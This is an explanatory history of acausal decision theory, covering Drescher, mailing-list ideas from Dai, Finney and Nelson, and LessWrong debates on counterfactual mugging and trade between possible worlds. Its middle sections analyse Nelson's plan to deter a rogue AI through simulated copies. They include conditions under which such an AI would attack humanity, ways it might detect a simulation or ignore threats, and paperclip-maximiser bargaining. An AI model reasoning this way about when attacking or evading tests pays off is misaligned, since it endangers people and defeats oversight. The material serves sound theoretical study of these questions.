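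The requirement that agents be identical or similar only partly distinguishes Drescher's ethics from acausal trade. Drescher relies on symmetry, and he concedes that the perfect symmetry of his Prisoner's Dilemma may seldom occur in real life. But his agents need to match only in the problem they are solving and their competence at solving it. Ann and Bill may differ in temperament, wealth and what they want for themselves. Acausal traders also need some correspondence between their choices.

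The larger difference is that Bill knows people like Ann exist and roughly what counts as helping someone, while an acausal trader may not know whether its partner exists or what would help it. Drescher's argument gives the trader a reason to keep its side of a bargain with a distant civilisation, but no way to find out what the bargain is.

### Causation under another name

A 2009 review of *Good and Real* on the Bayesian Investor blog accepts Drescher's conclusions but not his reasoning. Drescher presents the subjunctive relation as something between causation and correlation. The reviewer thinks it behaves much like causation and sees no reason to treat it as more than a correlation unless it is causation. In the reviewer's view, taking one box causes the money to be there, in an unfamiliar sense of "cause", and a choice may happen before the chooser notices that it has become irrevocable.

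When a predictor scans you, this is a reasonable way to make the link causal, because a choice you had effectively made before the scan can affect what the predictor does. The reviewer wants to treat superrationality similarly, but that fails when the partner is outside your light cone, for the same reason that precommitment fails.

Drescher does not call the link causal because he takes causes to come before their effects and causal relations to specify how the universe gets from one state to the next. Raising a hand therefore cannot cause anything that happened a billion years ago. He does not mean mere correlation either. With the transparent boxes, he still sees a reason to take one box after the million is in view, when no correlation makes it any more or less likely to be there.

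That leaves the question of what the link is. The hand-raising example suggests that if you acted differently, the past would have been whatever leads to your acting differently. This is too broad, because it would also give you a reason to drop the harmless habit that shares a cause with an illness. The past would then have been one that leads to your dropping it, and perhaps one without that cause. Drescher needs a way to count the predictor's million but not the illness, much as Leslie needed a reason to limit quasi-causation to behaviour. The obvious candidate is that the predictor simulates your reasoning, while the cause of the illness operates however you reason. But Drescher would then have to specify when two processes count as the same reasoning.

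Drescher agreed that a fully convincing case would need a theory of the "would be-if" relation, but the talk did not supply one. He described the book's attempt as a sketch of "a modified evidentialist theory" and hoped that LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues would find something more rigorous. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory was one attempt. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the computation that it and its predictors run.

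### Early readers

Daniel Dennett praised the book's originality on its jacket, but philosophers wrote little about it in its first few years. A LessWrong reader who looked for responses found few reviews and almost no citations, and worried that neither evidential nor causal theorists saw any need to answer Drescher. Even Clark, a sympathetic reviewer, said that the argument about acting for the sake of what already exists was not yet intuitive to him after a first pass.

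LessWrong readers often recommended the book to each other, mainly as a guide to thinking about minds and choices in mechanical terms, but they were more doubtful about its ethics. One participant who had talked with Drescher at length thought he was trying to derive far too much morality from decision theory, and saw his account of subjunctives as partial progress towards a solution.

Drescher also contributed to the forum's work. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, he proposed a "metacircular decision theory" in a LessWrong comment in August 2009, a week after Wei Dai's post on updateless decision theory, and the agent-simulates-predictor problem on a private mailing list in April 2010. Rice labels everything before 2006 "the bad old days" and lists Drescher's work, timeless decision theory and updateless decision theory as the main developments of 2006 to 2010.

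Drescher's adjectives "acausal" and "subjunctive" both became common in this literature. "Acausal" was an older word that he applied to links between means and ends. In their 2017 publication of functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between an agent's choice and an accurate prediction of it, which holds because both depend on the same computation.

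## Mailing-list proposals by Wei Dai, Hal Finney and Rolf Nelson, 1999 to 2008

Before Drescher's book appeared, a few programmers had begun to approach the same link between choices through a puzzle about observers. If reality contains every possible universe, and many copies of you, which of them are you? They met on the everything-list, a mailing list that Dai set up in January 1998. Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist, and suggested topics such as how to assign probabilities to the universe one is in.

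### Weighting observers by complexity

In *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) asked how copying affects the amount of conscious experience. He thought that two computers independently running the same AI program on the same inputs should count for twice as much as one. But suppose the second computer only copies the first one's memory after every step. There are then two instances of consciousness if it consists in information, but still only one if it consists in computation.

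List members thought that simple programs should contribute more to reality than complicated ones. This soon raised a difficulty, because a trivial program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually print a number that encodes any given mind, or a whole universe. It seemed to follow that we are probably numbers in a count. Dai answered that, to work out how much a program contributes to a mind, one should count both the information needed to create the mind and the information needed to locate it in the program's output. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates his message to 21 January 1999. Hal Finney, a developer of cryptographic software, restated the answer nine days later in the same thread (1999).

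Let *n* be the length in bits of the program that generates a universe, and *m* the length of the program that picks a particular observer out of it. The observer's weight is then roughly

1/2^(*n* + *m*).

For the counting program, *n* is tiny, but *m* is enormous, because specifying where a mind appears in the count requires writing out a number as long as a full description of the mind. The weight is therefore negligible. Finney applied the same reasoning to a vat of water. One could select a few of its billions of molecular collisions to match the firing of his neurons, but the program that selected them would have to contain something like a simulation of his brain.

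This view later became known as UDASSA, which Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains. The "universal distribution" gives the probability that a computer running a random program will print a particular string. The "absolute self-selection assumption" is that you should regard your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with those of greater weight more likely to be drawn. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* points out that, oddly, every extra bit needed to locate an observer halves that observer's weight. If you take ten more bits to locate than your neighbour, you have about a thousandth of your neighbour's weight, though you both feel equally real.

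Dai doubted the random draw from the start. On 28 January 1999 he wrote that it could not support any new conclusions, because information about who you actually are supersedes it. At most it could explain why you are not, for instance, a mind that formed briefly from bouncing air molecules.

### Two runs of the same program

In *SSA and game theory*, Dai (2002) asks what copies of a person should do. In the example, two copies, A and B, each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. The original person receives both prizes.

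| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's choice wins** | a good TV | a worse TV |
| **B's choice wins** | a stereo | a good TV |

Of the single prizes, the person likes the good TV most and the stereo least, but they would rather have a TV and a stereo than two TVs. If each copy thinks it is equally likely to be A or B and considers only the prize its own choice wins, both will choose option 2 because they prefer the worse TV to the stereo, and the person will end up with two TVs.

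Dai had earlier suggested that a copy should consider itself to be A and B at once, which leads to option 1. He withdrew the suggestion because he thought it gave a counterintuitive result for two prisoners with amnesia, neither of whom knows which prisoner he is. They get one year each if both cooperate and five years each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who considers himself to be both will cooperate, but mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium in this or any other one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

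Two days later Finney (2002), in *Re: SSA and game theory*, defended cooperation. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, identical down to the state of their random-number generators. Testing for a Nash equilibrium means considering what would happen if one player switched and the other did not, but here that is physically impossible. Only two of the four outcomes can occur, and mutual cooperation is the better one. Hofstadter had reached the same conclusion by assuming that both players were rational. Finney's condition is much narrower but clearer, because whether two computers are running the same program is a matter of fact.

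Finney then applied this to Newcomb's problem. The experimenter runs the subject's program until it chooses, rewinds it to the start, fills the boxes accordingly, and runs it again. The subject knows it will be run twice but cannot tell which run it is in. Its choice therefore has a 50 percent chance of determining how the experimenter fills the boxes, and Finney thought this might justify taking one box even on a causal analysis. With the usual prizes, taking one box instead of two gains $1,000,000 if this is the first run and loses $1,000 if it is the second, for an expected gain of $499,500. But the subject must care about the money the second run will collect, because the first run gets none.

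According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later said that Finney had come "pretty close to some of the ideas behind TDT". One difference from TDT is that Finney's subject takes one box because it might itself be the predictor's simulation. That reason would not apply if the predictor reasoned about the subject without simulating it.

### Choosing for every instance

On 29 March 2006, Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, described how an ideal agent would decide if it thought of itself as part of a mathematical structure. The agent would

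1. identify the structure that corresponds to itself at this moment,
2. identify all the larger structures that contain it,
3. decide which of these it cares about,
4. deduce, for each of its options, what would follow in each of those structures if it took that option, and
5. take the option whose consequences it prefers overall.

The agent is in all of the larger structures, so it doesn't need to work out which one it is in. It chooses by considering what would happen in all of them if its reasoning came out one way or the other. The earlier approach was to estimate the probability of being a particular observer. Dai later called the message a "proto-UDT", and in 2009 he developed the approach into updateless decision theory.

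Other list members were sceptical. Bruno Marchal thought the first step impossible except by guesswork, and said that infinitely many structures would contain any given observer. Brent Meeker objected that Dai's agent seemed both to be a mathematical structure and to stand outside it making decisions. Dai replied that the agent is a structure that cares and decides. He argued that it cannot deduce what it will do instead of deciding, because if a method for predicting one's own decisions existed, someone could build an AI that used it on itself and then did the opposite.

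This shows that no method of self-prediction can work for every agent, but it leaves open whether a less contrary agent could predict itself. If one could, the fourth step would have a problem. Mathematical structures do not change, so once an agent had proved it would take the first option, asking what follows from the second would mean asking what follows from a mathematical falsehood. Drescher's unfinished account of the "would be-if" relation has the same gap.

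Dai gave a sharper example in September 2007, in one of the messages he reprinted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and rolls a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you. You must then guess whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if you are right. If each face of the die corresponds to an equally weighted universe, there are 91 of you in the universe with the 0 and one in each of the other nine. If you are a random draw from these hundred, you should be 91 percent confident of a 0. But you all run the same program, so you will all give the same answer. Guessing 0 would get your family support in one universe, while guessing that it was not 0 would get them support in nine, so Dai would guess that it was not 0.

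In the thread *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Finney asked whether the 91 percent would be very convincing if the copies could diverge and live on for a while. It might be convincing as a forecast of what a copy will see when someone reveals the die. That forecast differs from the best guess because the scientist pays only once per universe. If he instead gave a treat to every copy that guessed right, 91 copies would benefit from guessing 0 and only nine from the other answer.

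Dai also gave up looking for a single correct weighting of universes, because different computers define different universal distributions, none of them uniquely suitable, and much of mathematics is not computable. He concluded that the weights could express how much an agent cares about what happens in each universe.

### Nelson's offer to an unfriendly AI

In August 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a practical use for an agent's uncertainty about where it is, in a post to the SL4 mailing list. The list covered superintelligence and other radical future technologies. Its members called a superintelligence "friendly" if it shared human values and "unfriendly" or "rogue" if it did not.

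Nelson assumed for simplicity that in 2040 there will be either a friendly AI or a rogue one whose only goal is to calculate some number, C, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI would turn the Earth into computing machinery, killing everyone. Nelson suggested that people publicly and credibly promise now that, if the friendly AI arrives, they will ask it in 2050 to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations, and run the copy until it decides whether to attack. They will switch the copy off before it can calculate C if it attacks, but let it finish if it instead makes itself friendly and looks for a harmless way to calculate C.

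A real rogue AI would have read the promise on the internet. It could not tell whether it was the real AI in 2040 or the copy in 2050, so it might hold back to be safe. Finney's subject was likewise unsure which run it was in.

The promise is an ordinary precommitment made before the two futures diverge, so it can causally affect both. Nelson's second version relies less on this precommitment. People promise only to ask the friendly AI which promise would have been most effective, and then to act as if they had made that one. The rogue AI would have to work out the friendly AI's answer for itself.

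A participant in a later LessWrong discussion calculated when such an offer would work. Let

- *B* be the AI's chance of completing C if it attacks and is not in a simulation,
- *G* its chance of completing C if it complies, and
- *R* its credence that it is not in a simulation.

Attacking in a simulation achieves nothing, so the AI ignores the offer if

*B* × *R* > *G*.

Suppose *B* is 0.9 and *G* is 0.5. If the AI thinks it 50 percent likely that it is in the real world, attacking is worth 0.45, so it complies. At 60 percent, attacking is worth 0.54, so it attacks. The turning point is 0.5/0.9, or about 56 percent, so the AI complies only if it thinks it at least 44 percent likely that it is in a simulation. Much less doubt is enough if *G* is close to *B*. If *G* were 0.89, the AI would comply if it thought a simulation just over 1 percent likely.

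Dai's die example suggests that running more copies of the rogue AI should not make it more willing to comply. Suppose the rogue future has a 90 percent chance of coming about, and in the other future the friendly AI would run nine copies. On average there will be 0.9 real rogue AIs and 0.9 simulated ones. An AI that thinks of itself as a random draw from these gives itself a 0.5 chance of being simulated, and complies. But if it only wants somebody to calculate C at least once, whichever future comes about, a policy of attacking succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A policy of complying succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, even if it never fails in the friendly future. The extra copies make no difference because they are all in the same unlikely future.

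### Objections and replies

One objection was that the AI could make itself unable to understand threats before it first looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated it would see this and have no reason to carry on with the threat. The reply was that people could resolve to switch off copies that attacked, whether or not those copies understood why. An AI that foresaw this would gain from blocking out threats only if *B* × *R* were greater than *G*, as before. This assumes that people can make their resolution before the AI makes its own, but neither side can observe which came first.

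Another participant doubted that anyone could simulate enough AIs, because a rogue AI might want to calculate digits of pi, large prime numbers, or any of thousands of other mathematical constants. The answer was that a random sample would be enough. If the friendly AI sampled goals in proportion to how likely they were to arise, an unusual goal would be equally rare among real and simulated AIs, so an AI that had it would have as much reason as any other to doubt that it was real. This works only to the extent that people can guess which rogue AIs were likely. It could also take a lot of resources, and one participant thought it would be ironic to reach a good future and then use all its resources to simulate disasters that never happened.

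The AI might also be able to tell a simulation from reality. A sceptic gave the example of car engines whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Others replied that an AI that had always been in a simulation would not know how detailed reality should be.

A more serious difficulty is that some goals cannot be met in a simulation. A calculation done in a simulation is still real, but an AI that wants real paperclips may not count simulated ones. It will reason that its actions can affect the number of paperclips only if it is not in a simulation, and that in that case it should attack. Defenders accepted this and restricted the proposal to AIs with suitable goals, such as completing a finite calculation.

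Nelson called the idea a possible last line of defence. He thought its chance of success was small but worth pursuing, given the stakes. Posts on his blog, including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), list other ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered that it might be in a simulation, or its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world was real. It might also create many simulated copies of itself, presumably so that it would more likely be one of its own simulations than one of ours. Nelson argued that an AI that dismissed the possibility of simulation would be irrational, because AIs in its position would do better on average if they took it seriously. That average counts every copy separately, and Dai's example calls this way of counting into question.

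Nelson also found that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar scheme in 2004. Its target was Dr. Evil, a human villain who learns that his enemies have made a perfect duplicate of him. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to let the threat deter him, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion.

### From deterrence to exchange

During the SL4 discussion, a member writing as Norman Noman and several others turned Nelson's one-sided threat into a mutual arrangement. Whichever AI came to power would simulate the AIs that might have come to power instead and reward those that would have shown restraint. Suppose the friendly and rogue futures are equally likely, a friendly AI could calculate C with a small part of its resources, and a rogue AI could spare humanity while giving up little. Without the arrangement, humanity survives in half of the possible futures and C is calculated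 in the other half. If both sides keep to the arrangement, both things happen in nearly all of them.

In this version, nobody has to commit first, and the rogue AI has as much reason as the friendly one to want the arrangement. Each side can simulate the other to find out what it would do, much as Tennenholtz's programs can by reading each other's text. But if each simulated the other in full, it would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. The members' sketch did not solve this problem.

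A participant in the later LessWrong discussion pointed out that such an exchange does not require the AI to doubt that its world is real. If the different futures all exist as branches of a quantum multiverse, a rogue AI that knew exactly where it was could still spare humanity because it expected the winners in other branches to run its calculation in return. It would need good reason to expect this and would have to care about what happened in branches it could never reach. The same arrangement could work with an AI that wanted paperclips, because a friendly AI could make real ones in its own branch. This kind of exchange fits later writers' definition of acausal trade.

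If only one future comes about, however, a rogue AI that knows it is real also knows that no friendly AI exists to repay it. It would have a reason to show restraint only if it cared about what would have happened in a world that never existed. Vladimir Nesov, who credited Nelson's idea, proposed trade with such worlds on LessWrong in 2009.

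## Trade between possible worlds on LessWrong, March to June 2009

Nesov began with a puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging*, which he posted on 19 March 2009. Omega, which is completely honest and predicts your choices reliably, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. Because the coin came up tails, Omega asks you for $100 and will give you nothing in return. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails.

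Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Anyone who knew about the game in advance would have good reason to commit themselves to paying, perhaps by signing a contract that would cost them $1,000 if they refused. But you hear about the game only after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign anything.

Nesov also rules out two other reasons to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot build a reputation. The coin also lands tails in nearly all branches of the quantum multiverse, if there is one, so hardly any of your counterparts collect the $10,000. Drescher's chooser leaves $1,000 behind in a transparent box but still receives a million, whereas Nesov's payer loses $100 and the only benefit is in a world that never existed.

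A commenter on the post pointed out an earlier version of the puzzle. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described some of Joshua Von Korff's ideas, including much the same game.

### Whether to pay once the coin has landed

The case for refusing is that you know the coin came up tails, so paying loses you $100 for certain. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, questions the two 0.5s in the calculation. They were the right probabilities before Omega spoke, but you no longer believe them when you have to choose.

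According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay. Your payment cannot affect what Omega would have done after heads, and it gives you no new evidence about a coin you already know came up tails. Timeless decision theory seems to give no definite answer. Yudkowsky argued for paying if Omega makes the same offer repeatedly, but a causal theorist could also agree to pay then, because paying this time would improve your chances next time. Updateless decision theory recommends paying even if Omega makes the offer only once.

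One commenter defended paying by describing what could happen if the coin lands heads. Omega apologises and tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated asking you for $100 and you refused. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. The commenter concluded that if you want to be that sort of person, you have to pay when the coin lands tails.

Gauthier took the same step from having a good disposition to acting on it, and causal theorists can resist it in the same way. The apology also comes from the case where the coin landed heads, and the person Omega is asking for money already knows it landed tails.

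Other participants looked for an everyday case. In one example, a company is selling its last two tickets for a $10,000 prize at $100 each, and one of them must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably say you should pay him back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to maintain and may want similar favours from him in future. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if you were someone who would not have repaid him. Much of the intuition that you should pay Bob seems to come from features that Nesov had removed from his puzzle.

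A second predictor, to which a commenter gave the name No-mega, poses a more serious problem. It gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega, and asks for nothing. Let *p* be the chance that you meet No-mega rather than Omega. With Nesov's prizes, paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*), and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 percent. If the two predictors were equally likely, refusing would be worth about twice as much.

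One reply was that you can ignore No-mega because Omega is standing in front of you. But someone who pays because of how things looked before the toss cannot easily use this reply, since they ignore the news that the coin came up tails and would need a reason to treat the news of Omega's appearance differently. A later commenter who made a similar calculation concluded that the usual explanations of why an updateless agent pays were incomplete. Whether the agent should pay depends on which predictors it considered likely at the start, and on how far back that start should be.

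Another commenter later suggested a symmetrical version that makes paying look better. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and it pays $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. But however the coin lands, handing over the $100 doesn't affect whether you get the $10,000. It benefits the version of you who sees the coin land the other way. In June, Nesov described exchanges of this kind between agents with different goals.

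### Dai's problem with independence

The occasion was Dai's post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 7 June 2009. It questioned the Axiom of Independence, a basic assumption of expected utility theory. Suppose two gambles on a coin toss both give you C on tails, but on heads one gives you A and the other gives you B. The axiom requires you to prefer the first gamble exactly when you prefer A to B. C should make no difference, since you will never get it together with A or B. The axiom lets you work out the value of a choice in each possible world separately and then take a weighted average.

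Dai thought this made sense for uncertainty about what the world is like, but not for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when you are in it. Two places in the same world can affect each other, and what you want at one may depend on what happens at the other.

His example resembles his earlier puzzles about copies. Someone copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You don't know which vaccine works, and you want at least one of you to get it. You and your copy will press the same button, so you should press C.

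It is hard to get this answer by valuing each room separately. You want the vaccine your counterpart isn't getting, so "I get vaccine A" has no value of its own. You could instead value the result for both rooms together, but that result is the same whichever room you are in, so the probability of being the original plays no part in the decision. Dai concluded that nobody quite knew what such probabilities meant.

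Nesov replied on the same day that the problem affected every kind of uncertainty, not only indexical uncertainty, because "possible worlds can trade with each other". He added that independence was only an approximation, which worked well enough for people because they were not intelligent enough to study other possible worlds closely. Possible worlds cannot exchange information physically, as two places in one world can, so the only link between them is a mind that works out what would have happened.

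Counterfactual mugging shows what he meant. In his view, whether you should pay after tails depends on what Omega would have done after heads. The game is a counterexample to evaluating each possible world by itself, but not, strictly, to the axiom, which compares gambles that share the same C. In Omega's game, C cannot stay the same, because what you would get after heads depends on what you do after tails.

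Dai asked what sort of decision theory could handle this. Nesov answered that an agent should choose one strategy for every situation it might be in, and then play its part in that strategy. An agent that knows where it is can make a move that suits the place, but one that doesn't know has to make the same move everywhere it might be, as the two copies do when they press C. He then suggested treating one agent's actions in different situations as the actions of separate agents who share the same preferences. If it made sense for those agents to cooperate, he saw no reason why agents with different preferences shouldn't cooperate too. Nesov's agents only had to take part in the same overall strategy, rather than face the same kind of choice as Drescher had required. But he did not explain how an agent would calculate that strategy.

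### One compromise or many agents

Dai concluded from this that every sufficiently intelligent and reflective agent in every possible world should end up with the same compromise preferences. He started with two agents in the same world who know each other's source code. Yudkowsky had argued that such agents should cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and Dai thought one way to do so was to adopt a common set of preferences. He then extended the argument to two agents in different possible worlds who have identified each other. Each should adopt the common preferences because it expects the other to do the same. This could continue from pair to pair or happen among all the agents at once.

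He had already started two threads about merging on the SL4 mailing list in 2008, "trade or merge?" and "Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers". He added that the merged preferences might not take the form of maximising expected utility.

Nesov agreed about the cooperation but did not think anyone had to change their preferences. He saw merging as just a way of looking at the system. You can regard three cooperating agents as three separate agents, as one agent cooperating with a merged pair, or as a single agent, without changing anything about them.

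It makes no practical difference which of them is right as long as everyone does their part, but it does matter if an agent turns out to be mistaken about its partners. An agent that has really replaced its goals with a compromise will keep serving its partner's goals even after it learns that the partner never reciprocated, while one that has kept its own goals will stop. Nesov's version is closer to what people usually mean by trade.

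He did require the joint plan to be a Pareto improvement over anything that a smaller group of the agents could achieve by cooperating among themselves, since otherwise that group would do better without the rest. Dai, who was just learning cooperative game theory, noticed that this condition resembled that field's concept of the core, the set of outcomes that no player or group of players can improve on by acting on their own.

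Nesov was not sure that the two ideas matched, because his joint plan might require an agent to do something that was not in its interest once the others had acted. Dai replied that the core allows this. For example, suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player loses 1. Mutual cooperation is in the core even though each player would gain by defecting. One can think of the game as having two stages. The players first make an agreement, and anyone who dislikes it can leave. They then carry it out, and nobody may deviate.

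Isolated agents have no first stage, so each has to work out for itself which agreement they would all have reached, and nothing prevents them from deviating afterwards. Cooperative game theory can therefore describe which agreements would be worth making, but it assumes that agents can make and keep them. Dai posted an introduction to the subject on LessWrong in July.

Nesov later became more cautious. When a participant asked whether "cooperation" was a misleading word for this, he agreed. He wrote that it was better to say there was probably "some acausal morally relevant interaction" in which the agents work on their own goals.

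### Two agents on two sides of a fork

One commenter in the thread did not believe that possible worlds could trade, and counterfactual mugging did not change his mind. He said you should keep your $100 because the game is over. Nesov answered with an example that has since become a model for this kind of trade.

A single world can develop in two ways, each with a 50 percent probability. Agent A appears in one branch and agent B in the other. Each agent can use its branch to produce either an amount U1 of what it wants or a larger amount U2 of what the other agent wants. With U1 = 1 and U2 = 10, their expected values before the fork are as follows.

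| | By A's standards | By B's standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Each serves itself** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| **Each serves the other** | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

A and B each expect ten times as much if they trade, and all of it comes from the other's branch. They gain because each happens to be better placed to supply what the other wants, which is also the reason for much ordinary trade.

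As with the $100, the calculation is made from the point of view of someone before the fork. Once A exists, it knows which branch it is in and gains nothing there by serving B. Nesov said that anyone who accepted paying Omega should accept this deal too, provided each agent could tell whether the other would keep to it. A and B have to do without Omega, which in counterfactual mugging makes the prediction and guarantees the payment.

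The sceptic pointed to this gap. He said that putting two agents in separate possible worlds is no different from putting two prisoners in separate cells. Everyone knows that both prisoners would do better by cooperating, but knowing this does not make them cooperate. Nesov needed a mechanism that would also work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he had not provided one.

The objection seems right as far as it goes. The fork shows that trade would be worthwhile, but not why either agent should expect it. To explain this, Dai had assumed that the agents know each other's source code, but an agent cannot inspect the code of something that never existed. It would have to work out what that code would have been. *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a later LessWrong post, makes this easier by having one programmer, Alice, write two AIs that differ only in their goals and toss a coin to decide which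 to start. Whichever AI she starts could get a good idea of how the other would have reasoned by examining its own reasoning.

### Probability as bargaining power

Nesov gave the example only for equal odds, but the same arithmetic works for others. Let *p* be the probability of A's branch. If each agent serves itself, A can expect *p* and B can expect 1 − *p*. If each serves the other, A can expect 10 × (1 − *p*) and B can expect 10 × *p*. A gains from the exchange only if

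10 × (1 − *p*) > *p*, which means *p* < 10/11,

and B gains only if

10 × *p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/11.

Both therefore gain only if A's branch has a probability between 1/11 and 10/11 (about 9 to 91 percent). At 95 percent, trading lowers A's expected value from 0.95 to 0.5, because B's branch is too unlikely to make up for A's loss.

These limits apply only if each agent must devote its whole branch to the other's goals. Agents that can divide their resources can still trade at more extreme odds. With *p* at 95 percent, suppose that B devotes its whole branch to A's goals, while A devotes a fifth of its branch to B's. A can then expect 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.26, up from 0.95 without the trade, and B can expect 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9, up from 0.05.

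Probability therefore works somewhat like wealth, because an agent that was more likely to come about offers help that is worth more in expectation, and it has to give up less of its own branch in return. When Nesov explained this in the thread, Dai remarked that probability seemed to determine an agent's bargaining power.

### A paperclip maximiser that spares something for humanity

Nesov had noticed a few weeks earlier that this might give humanity a share of the future even if it failed to build a friendly AI. He imagined a paperclip maximiser, the forum's stock example of an unfriendly AI, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might wipe out humanity and only later, when reflecting on its decisions, notice that people could have built a friendly AI instead. It would then set aside some of its resources for human values and restore humanity from whatever information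 had survived. In return, the friendly AI would have made some paperclips if it had been built instead.

Nelson's rogue AI holds back because it might be in a simulation, whereas Nesov's knows which world it is in and acts for the sake of paperclips in a world that never existed. Nesov's AI also might not hold back before it reflects, and restoring people afterwards may not count as their survival.

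The size of humanity's share would depend on how likely a friendly AI had been. A trade is also worth making only if both sides gain, and a commenter on *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* argued that they could, because humans are averse to risk and would rather be sure of 40 percent of the universe than stake everything on Alice's coin. A paperclip maximiser that cares only about the expected number of paperclips would rather have 60 percent of the universe whichever way the coin lands than all of it on only one outcome. Both therefore gain if the friendly AI gives up 60 percent of its universe and the paperclip maximiser gives up 40 percent of its own.

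A very small share might still be worth a lot. Suppose that the value humanity gets from the universe grows with the square root of the share humanity controls, so that a quarter of the universe is half as good as all of it. Suppose also that the friendly AI had only a 1 percent chance of being built. It would give half its resources to paperclips, and the paperclip maximiser would give 0.5 percent of its resources to humanity.

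- The paperclip maximiser can expect 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.99005 of a universe of paperclips, slightly more than the 0.99 it would have had alone.
- Humanity can expect 0.01 × √0.5 + 0.99 × √0.005 = 0.077, nearly eight times the 0.01 it would have had alone.

The paperclip maximiser barely gains from the trade, so it might refuse if working out the deal used even a small amount of resources. Writers later argued at length about whether an unfriendly AI would spare humanity.

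### Too many possible goals

A participant writing as orthonormal thought the proposal looked fishy. An AI might have had any of a vast number of goals, many of them in conflict, and human values are a tiny fraction of these. If the paperclip maximiser gave more weight to simpler goals, as people on the forum often thought a reasoner should, then human values would hardly count because they are so complicated, and humans would get almost none of whatever it set aside for others.

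Nesov replied that the weight of a set of goals depends roughly on how likely it was that someone would launch an AI with those goals, and that their simplicity does not matter in itself. He argued that human values get a real share because people are trying to build a friendly AI and have some real chance of succeeding, not because humans have any special standing.

The number of other goals may also matter less than it seems. Suppose that the 99 percent chance of an unfriendly AI is divided equally among 99 different goals, so that each is as likely as the friendly AI. The friendly AI then has to divide half of its universe 99 ways, and each goal gets only about 0.505 percent. But each unfriendly AI is also 99 times less likely to have to give anything up, so it is still slightly better off if it gives humanity 0.5 percent of its own universe. Humanity's expected share is the same as before.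 The friendly AI does have to know what all 99 would have wanted, which would be much harder with billions of possible goals.

Another participant then asked where the probabilities were supposed to come from. By the time the paperclip maximiser considers the trade, it knows that nobody built a friendly AI. If it can reason from an earlier time when someone might have built one, it can also reason from a time when humanity might never have evolved. Human values would then get a negligible share, because so many other things could have happened.

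Nesov answered that an agent has no reason to care about other possible agents' goals for their own sake, only about whether those agents would help it in exchange for its help. Information about what might have happened before the first powerful AI may be too sparse or garbled for that AI to identify partners and work out what they want. Most of the possibilities would then average out to nothing in particular. A friendly AI that people nearly built is easier to identify, because it would share the paperclip maximiser's history until recently.

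This is a good reply to the worry about swamping. Going further back makes the friendly AI less likely, but it makes the human-built paperclip maximiser less likely by the same factor, so the terms between those two need not change. The reply is less helpful on the question about the probabilities, because two AIs that share a history could still disagree about how close people came to building a friendly one, and each would benefit from a different answer.

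### No agreed terms

Dai saw that the agents would need a rule for turning their probabilities, preferences and resources into a single compromise. He asked whether the rule had to be uniquely fair or obvious, so that everyone could adopt it without discussion, and whether Nesov had one in mind. Nesov suggested that each agent's weight in the compromise should come from its control over the world. He also thought it might be possible to divide the agents into elementary preferences, and that requiring the joint plan to improve on the plan of every smaller group might then settle the details.

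It is not enough in the two-branch example. Suppose the odds are equal and B devotes its whole branch to A, while A devotes only 11 percent of its branch to B. A can then expect 5.445 and B 0.55. Both do better than the 0.5 they would get alone, so neither has reason to leave, but A takes nearly all the gain. The opposite deal also passes this test, as does every deal in between.

An even split is the obvious choice here because the agents are in identical positions. A paperclip maximiser and a friendly AI are in different positions and have no common unit for comparing paperclips with human welfare. If A and B each assumed the deal that favoured itself, each would give up 11 percent of its branch and could expect 0.995, about twice what it would get without trading but only a fifth of what it could have had.

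### Value in a world one never reaches

A different objection was that whatever A produces for B is in A's branch, where B does not exist. Nobody there can use it, and nothing can carry it to B's branch. The participant who raised this objection was willing to pay Omega, because the $10,000 would have come to him, but he saw no such benefit in the fork.

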